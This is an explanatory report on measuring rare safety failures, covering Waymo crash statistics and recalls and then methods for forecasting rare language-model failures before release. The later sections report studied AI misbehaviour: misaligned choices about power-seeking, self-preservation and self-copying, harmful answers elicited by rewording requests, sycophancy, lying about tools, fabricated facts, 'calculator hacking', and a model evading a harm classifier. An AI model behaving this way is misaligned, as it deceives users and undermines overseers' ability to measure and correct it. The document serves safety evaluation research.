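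Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure how its service changes the status quo. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The point about data is fair, but a rough calculation is still possible. If excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the benchmark for serious crashes, Waymo's 3 crashes would compare with 29 expected, a reduction of 90%.

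Other studies use different comparison groups. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses Uber drivers in San Francisco as one comparison group. Waymo says no public data would allow such a comparison with professional drivers across many cities and outcomes.

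Some corrections improve Waymo's results. Robotaxis do much of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are highest. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimated in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with this adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (interval 77 to 88), 86% fewer with airbag deployments (80 to 93) and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100) over their first 127 million miles. Waymo employees wrote both this paper and the mileage studies, so the agreement with IIHS on injury crashes is more valuable.

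### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for one. It includes them in the category of serious injury or death, which has three crashes, so at most three were fatal. For three events in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.8/n, or about 2.9 per 100 million miles, more than double the national death rate of 1.09.

Even if none of the three was fatal, the bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. Waymo has still driven slightly less than the 275 million miles required in RAND's calculation. The comparison with the human rate is also loose, because the national rate is based on people killed on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes on surface streets.

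The company argues that its cars are designed to eliminate or mitigate leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. This probably has some effect. But to estimate a death rate from three serious crashes, an analyst has to assume that the software's serious crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' are, and three crashes are too few to check this.

### From one city, release or road type to the next

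The total also hides how unevenly Waymo's evidence is spread. The expected numbers below again follow from the published rates.

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | 95% upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
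| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, which it first included in an analysis in June 2026, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported. But a driver with the city's average rate of serious crashes would have a 15% chance of covering the distance Waymo drove there without having one. The evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Atlanta on this measure therefore comes mostly from the other four cities.

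To predict Waymo's safety in a new city, an analyst can assume that either its crash rate or its percentage advantage over local drivers will stay the same. The injury data favour the first assumption, though they cover only five areas. Waymo's own injury rate ranges across those areas from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, a factor of 1.7. As a share of the local human rate, it ranges from 10% in San Francisco to 35% in Los Angeles, a factor of 3.5. Applying the overall 82% reduction to a new city would therefore mean extrapolating the less stable quantity.

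Neither assumption helps with conditions absent from all five areas. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall, and in July 2026 it was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver. It had also begun testing its software on a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

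Software releases pose a similar problem. Waymo pools the data from all of them, so the published rate is an average weighted by mileage. Suppose 95% of the miles came from releases with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and the newest release, with the other 5%, had ten times that rate. The newest release would then have caused one or two serious crashes, too few to distinguish from bad luck.

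Waymo defends pooling data across software releases because smaller samples have less statistical power, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Studies of automatic emergency braking also pool systems, even from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of a technology, but an approval decision is about one release. To use pooled data for that decision, the analyst must assume that the new software is no more dangerous than the average of its predecessors.

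The time needed to judge a software release on its own driving record depends on the outcome measured. A release must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its serious-crash rate is no higher than the human rate. The fleet's total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's figures, to 271.3 million at the end of June, or almost 4 million miles a week. If every car ran the new release, the fleet would cover 14 million miles in under four weeks. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take well over a year, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then. In both cases, the release would already be carrying passengers while the company gathered the evidence.

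Waymo treats its road record as evidence about its approval process, arguing that if the process has approved safe software before, it will probably do so again in new areas. This argument holds only if future releases and cities resemble the earlier ones in whatever makes them hard to assess. Freeways test the argument because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to include them in its crash statistics, so passengers there depended entirely on the approval process.

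### Failures without a crash

In 2026 Waymo filed a series of safety recalls with NHTSA. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. In June the company recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. In some, robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two recalls that covered all 4,488 of the company's cars. Robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped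 for police officers' hand signals.

In the spring, Waymo recalled cars over how they handled flooded roads. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* describes an incident on 20 April in which an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the hazard and slowed the car, but then drove it into the water. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

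The school-bus recall is the most troubling example for a safety case, because the fix may not have worked. NHTSA had documented Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall that December. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a query into whether the update had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Butler and Finelli objected to reliability growth models because they assume every correction works, and that objection applies here too.

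The crash rates could not have revealed these failures. The freeway incidents happened on roads that the statistics exclude. Nobody was hurt in the San Antonio flood, and Waymo's recall filing on school buses reported no collisions. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete, and these cases support their view. To bound the rate of school-bus violations, Waymo would need to count its cars' encounters with stopped buses. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, at 95% confidence, that the cars pass illegally in no more than one in 1,000 encounters. Waymo could stage many of these encounters on a closed course.

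These failures also undermine the assumption of independence behind the intervals. One human driver ignoring a stop arm is little evidence that the next driver will, but every Waymo car with the same software has the same fault. A storm or a new type of roadworks can therefore trigger it in many cars in one day. An interval calculated from a record gathered mostly in dry weather would then be too narrow for the year as a whole.

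### The Cruise crash and the pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, struck her and stopped. The other driver had largely caused her injuries up to that point. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded as designed for that case, by pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

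Pulling over is a sensible recovery procedure after most minor collisions because it clears the lane. Here the car began pulling over promptly, and doing so caused further injury. The formula for the coding agent included s, the chance that a response comes too late, but not the chance that the response itself does harm. The formula needs another term for this harm, which is the number of responses (including responses to false alarms) multiplied by the probability that a response injures someone.

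Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. In the recall notice, the company estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such crashes over the distance that Waymo has now driven. Waymo has had 3 serious crashes of any kind, so a fault in the recovery procedure could have raised the total to between two and ten times that number.

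At the time, Cruise could not have found a fault this rare by counting crashes. Chen and Shladover had only about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles for their 2024 comparison. The fault was much easier to trigger in a staged test, with a dummy in front of the car or beneath it. To show at 95% confidence that the car moves off in at most 1% of such cases, a tester needs to run about 300 trials, spread over the positions in which a person might end up, and the car must stay still in all of them.

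NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. Waymo's crash rates rely on reports submitted to NHTSA under the same order, so they depend on each operator describing its own crashes fully.

Stopping can also be unsafe. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. An operator therefore has to measure how often its cars stop when they should move, separately from how often they fail to stop when they should.

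## Forecasting rare language-model outputs from small tests

Waymo can measure crash rates directly because its fleet drives so many miles. The developer of a language model usually wants a failure bound before release, when it may have only a thousand test queries to represent the millions or billions that users will send. Even if all 1,000 pass, the 95% upper bound is still about 300 failures in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

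An ordinary test records only whether each answer passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would pass almost any ordinary test, but with an elicitation probability of 10^-4 it is far riskier than a query at 10^-9. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. They used this regularity to forecast risks in deployments up to 900 times larger than the test.

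### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose that users send n queries, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk:

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

behaviour frequency = the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The worst-query risk is the elicitation probability of the most effective query that anyone sends. The behaviour frequency measures how many queries produce the behaviour with a probability above τ, for example more than half the time if τ is 0.5. The aggregate risk is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when each query gets one answer, so a per-deployment bound has to limit this risk. It can be high even when the other two are low. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10^-5, the aggregate risk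 is 63%.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The risk usually comes mostly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test contains almost none of these. The forecast therefore has to extend the upper tail of the distribution beyond anything the tester has observed. To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

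ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for a probability of one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival probability. The central assumption is that the logarithm of S falls along a straight line once the scores are high enough:

ln S(ψ) = b − cψ

The tester estimates b and c by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/n. Substituting this into the line and solving gives

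ψ(n) = (ln n + b)/c, and therefore p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The forecast worst-query risk for n queries is p(n). The line implies that −ln p(n) is proportional to n^(−1/c). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −ln p(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/c), so the forecast is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 10^-4, the tenth highest is 10^-6, and, for simplicity, the other eight lie exactly on the line between them. About one query in 1,000 reaches the highest value, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for 10,000 queries, so the forecast highest probability is 10^-2.67, or about 0.002.

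| Queries, n | Score, ψ(n) | Worst-query risk, p(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

The other two measures come from the same line. A query that produces the behaviour more than one time in ten should turn up about once in 2.6 million queries. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the aggregate risk is a little over 10%. This is several times the worst-query risk, because the next-worst hundred or so queries each have a smaller chance of producing the behaviour. To calculate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw random elicitation probabilities from the measured distribution, and from the fitted line for values too rare to appear in the test.

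The ordinary test, with one answer per query, would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing this behaviour. But the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest elicitation probability were 10^-3 instead of 10^-4, and the other eight again lay on the line between it and the tenth, the worst-query risk at 100,000 queries would be 0.18 instead of 0.017.

### Why the line might be straight

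Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, provides part of the justification. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which the logarithm of the survival probability is approximately linear. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to follow this form because of an analogy with training. As developers train a model with more computation, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that it may follow a similar law. They present this as intuition and do not prove it.

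Even if the Gumbel form is correct, the logarithm of the survival probability need not follow a straight line across several orders of magnitude. For normally distributed scores, which belong to the same class, it keeps bending downwards. A line through the top ten scores would then overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. The line would dangerously underestimate the risk if the tail flattened out beyond the test, for instance because one query in 50,000 uses a phrasing that defeats the model's training entirely.

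Measuring elicitation probabilities also doesn't tighten the guaranteed bound. If none of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability above 10^-4, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 queries in 1,000 exceed that value. Those 3 could fail every time, so the guarantee still allows about 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The reduction from 300 possible failures to a forecast well below one comes entirely from the assumption about the tail's shape.

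### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for information about it. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with measurements from the deployment sets. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

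The baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, instead of fitting a line to the top ten. Jones and colleagues call it the log-normal method. They measured accuracy mainly by log error, the number of orders of magnitude between forecast and outcome.

| What they forecast | Average log error, line through top ten | Average log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
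| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. Individual errors varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk came within one order of magnitude of the outcome. If that figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with larger evaluation sets. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average log error of the line method by 0.68, but that of the baseline by only 0.08. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within one order of magnitude 86%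 of the time.

The direction of the errors matters more to a safety case than their size. The line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, a clear improvement on the baseline's 72%, but a 95% upper bound may be too low in at most 5% of cases. A developer who used the forecast as a bound in a safety case would understate the risk about one time in three. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things their method still lacks.

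In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence that the researchers had written beforehand. They could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, which takes little compute. But measuring only that sentence understates the risk, because a model can convey the same information in many other words. As a check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a substance-specific keyword. In this smaller experiment, with deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the method's average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set. When the deployment contained a query with an elicitation probability above one half and the evaluation set did not, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

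The second set of tests involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model for use in its own product, and asked whether any of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make a misaligned choice. The test used 107 two-option questions on power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. The log errors for worst-query risk in the table are small partly because the relevant probabilities in a two-option question are often large and cannot exceed 1. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of the misaligned choice above one half, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can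 respond in its own words.

### What the forecasts assume

Every forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is the strictest form of the transport assumption. The experiments met this assumption because the researchers randomly split one pool of generated queries. The researchers suggest that a developer could come close to meeting it by drawing the evaluation set from past usage or from a small beta test. The assumption is hardest to defend for misuse, since attackers change their queries in response to what the model refuses.

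The deployments were also small by commercial standards, at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance Jones and colleagues tested, although they argue that a billion requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In a related experiment on choosing between two models for automated attack testing, they found that the forecasts ran slightly too high and that the overestimate grew with the distance extrapolated.

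They propose using the same method after release to track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would weaken both objections, because the data would come from the deployment itself and each forecast would not need to extend as far ahead.

### Sampling from a less-aligned copy of the model

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities as inputs, and estimating them by plain sampling takes many samples. If a tester samples 100 answers to one query and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on that query's failure probability is still 3%. Many benchmarks use fewer samples than that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. The models performed similarly with one to three answers per prompt,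 but 20 to 100 answers per prompt showed that failure rates varied substantially with temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five open models by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

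To avoid sampling on this scale, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create a modified copy of the model that is less inclined to refuse, called the proposal model, and sample from that instead. Harmful answers are then common enough to study. Each one counts for less than a full failure, according to how much likelier the copy was to produce it. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

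(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 samples and the copy does so once in 10. If the copy makes every harmful answer 1,000 times likelier, each harmful answer sampled from it gets a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, which is the correct value of 10^-4. By comparison, 500 samples from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided that the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original model's behaviour back into the copy.

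Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^-4. In tests on two of the models, the method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. But the comparison with brute force becomes weak for rarer events. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, too low for brute force on this scale to confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

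Their most important result for safety cases is that rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimate rose from about 10^-6 to 0.19 in the most harmful paraphrase. Plain sampling confirmed the pattern on a subset of 100 requests, where Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A low probability of a harmful answer to one phrasing is therefore poor evidence about how the model will respond to a user who words the same request differently.

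Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-query risk among the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were close, but the split was random, so paraphrases of the same request presumably ended up on both sides, which makes the task easier than predicting new topics. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the evaluation set. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any n. A developer could combine the two methods by using importance-sampling estimates in the straight-line forecast, in place of the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used. Angell and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

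### Failures that the copy does not produce

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the error of an importance-sampling estimate has two sources. Let g be how often the copy produces the failure, and let D measure how unevenly the copy covers the different ways of failing (D is zero if it makes each of them likelier by the same factor). The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is then

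(1/k) · [(1 − g)/g + D/g]

In the example above, with g = 0.1, D = 0 and 500 samples, the typical error is about 13% of the true value. Plain sampling would need more than half a million samples to do as well, about 1,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues measured a much smaller advantage, a factor of 10 to 20, partly because many of their queries were less rare than in this example. Uneven coverage probably contributed too.

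A small example shows why uneven coverage is dangerous. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, one with probability 10^-8 and the other with probability 9 × 10^-8, for a total of 10^-7. The copy produces the first failure half the time and the second only once in a million samples. A tester who draws 128 samples will almost always see only the first failure, about 64 times, with the same small weight each time. The estimate is then about 10^-8, ten times too low, and nothing in the data looks wrong. The method is still unbiased, because in roughly one run out of 8,000 the second failure appears and makes the estimate thousands of times too high. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the observed weights to certify coverage of failures that never appeared.

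Their own method trains the copy in small steps. One term in the training objective makes the failure more likely, and another keeps the copy close to the original so that it does not settle on a few easily found failures. The training needs no examples of the failure, only a related quantity that the developer can calculate for any output. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, this might be the probability that it issues any delete command. The quantity can include harmless deletions, which only waste samples, but if it leaves out some of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate can be badly wrong.

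Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10^-9, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output. For those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when the training of the copy is counted. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability.

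A developer could in principle multiply such an estimate by 16 and use the result as a cautious bound. But the factor comes from small models and events with known probabilities, so the developer would have to assume it also holds for a large model and a failure whose probability nobody can check.

### Penalising estimates that are too low

Comparing estimators requires a rule for scoring their errors, and common rules treat low and high estimates very differently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scoring rules with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

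∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

Setting α to 0 gives squared error, up to a constant factor, and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier research on rare outputs used. The small constant ε keeps the Itakura–Saito loss finite when an estimator returns zero, as estimators often do for very rare events. The rule is "proper" because the honest estimate p = q has the lowest loss for every value of α.

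If we ignore ε, the integral gives the penalty for an estimate ten times too low, relative to the penalty for one ten times too high.

| α | Penalty for a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 4.8 |
| 3 | 100 |

Squared error is a particularly bad choice for safety because it penalizes a tenfold overestimate a hundred times as much as a tenfold underestimate. The ranking of estimators can depend on α. Parulekar and Liu compared two methods that use a model's internal activations, testing them on transformers with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Under roughly symmetric penalties, their own method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Under heavy penalties for underestimates, the older method could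 score better because it tends to overestimate.

A developer should therefore choose α before comparing estimators, for the same reason it sets the acceptance criterion before testing. The rule works only when someone already knows the true probabilities, so it can help select an estimator but cannot score the estimate for a real deployment.

### A bound that can only refute

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but no upper bound. They treat all possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns a probability to each branch, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of that partial answer. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count every continuation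 of it as harmful too. The total probability of the harmful paths found so far therefore cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search has covered little of the tree.

If a search finds two separate harmful paths with probabilities of 3 × 10^-7 and 10^-7, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 4 × 10^-7. This lower bound has no confidence level because it involves no sampling. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search using features inside the model that tend to accompany harmful answers. If those features are misleading, the search finds less and the bound is weaker but still valid.

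They compared the tree search with sampling, using the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence and a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each method. Sampling found no harmful answers, so all its lower bounds were zero. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B at the standard temperature of 1, the tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10^-7 and sampling gave an upper bound of 0.05. For Phi-4 on another prompt, the lower bound was at most 3 × 10^-14 and the upper bound at least 0.25, a range of about thirteen orders of magnitude. The upper bound was this high because 1,000 tokens amount to only about a dozen complete answers.

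A lower bound of this kind can refute a safety claim. Suppose a developer claims at most a 1% chance of any harmful answer in a pilot of one million queries, all of which are expected to be this one prompt. If the lower bound is 4 × 10^-7 per answer and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at least 33%, so the claim is false.

However, a small lower bound can't establish the claim, because the search may have missed harmful answers, and the bound can only rise as the search continues. To prove that the probability is at most 10^-8, the search would have to find harmless answers that together account for 99.999999% of the probability. Even for GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. If a model spreads its probability over many phrasings, such a proof would be infeasible. For a safety case, the tree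 search is therefore a way to look for defeaters.

### Errors in the labels

All of these methods need something that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For large samples this is usually a classifier, often another language model, and its mistakes carry over into every estimate. Let p be the true failure rate, r the classifier's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it labels as failures. The rate the tester measures by plain sampling is then

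p·r + (1 − p)·f

With p = 10^-6, r = 0.9 and f = 10^-4, the measured rate is about 10^-4, which is a hundred times too high, and almost all the answers counted as failures are false positives. Sampling more answers will not bring the measured rate below about f. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 10^-6, the tester would need about 3 million answers known to be harmless, none of which the classifier labels as a failure.

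Importance sampling can make false positives worse. The modified copy refuses less often than the original model, so an ordinary refusal in its output tends to have a weight slightly above 1. If the classifier mislabels one such refusal as harmful among 500 samples, the estimate rises by more than 0.002, which is twenty times the true value in the 10^-4 example. But a person can read all 500 answers and correct the labels, which nobody could do for millions of plain samples. The tree search also lists the harmful answers it found, so a person can check them, and its lower bound holds if that person confirms they are harmful.

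The results above depend on how each study decided which answers were harmful. In the three experiments for which Nazeri and colleagues list their classifier, it counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of a short list of words or phrases. The proven bounds therefore apply to the probability that a listed word or phrase appears, even in a warning. Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences and keywords, which also miss harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues used a language-model judge that scored answers from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, so their estimates also depend on that threshold.

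Missed failures are harder to correct than false positives. A person can read every answer that the classifier flags, but the failures it misses are spread among all the answers it passes. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and find nothing harmful, up to 1 in 1,000 of them could still be harmful. That bound is far too weak to support a claim of 10^-6. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful output that evades the classifier. More samples would then make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true failure rate.

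## Replaying user traffic to predict behaviour after release

The language-model forecasts described above assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. OpenAI has built a test that comes closer to meeting this assumption than most. Before a release, the new model answers a large sample of past users' messages, and a grader counts how often it misbehaves. After the release, the same grader counts how often the model misbehaves with real users, which shows how far off the forecast was. OpenAI's researchers began writing about tests of this kind in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with outcomes for three releases in the GPT-5 series, the models behind ChatGPT.

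### From a past conversation to a forecast

Suppose that users are talking to GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to forecast how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave. The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
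2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another language model labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

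The fifth step tests the transport assumption directly by comparing the failure rate in the test with the failure rate in use, both measured in the same way. The comparison cannot reveal failures that the grader misses, though. If the grader misses nine lies out of ten both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though most lies went uncounted.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of disallowed content and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts don't cover business customers, outside developers who use the models through the API, conversations with attached files, or anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, because the sample excluded them.

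### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Selected GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the errors varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Actual rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
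| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

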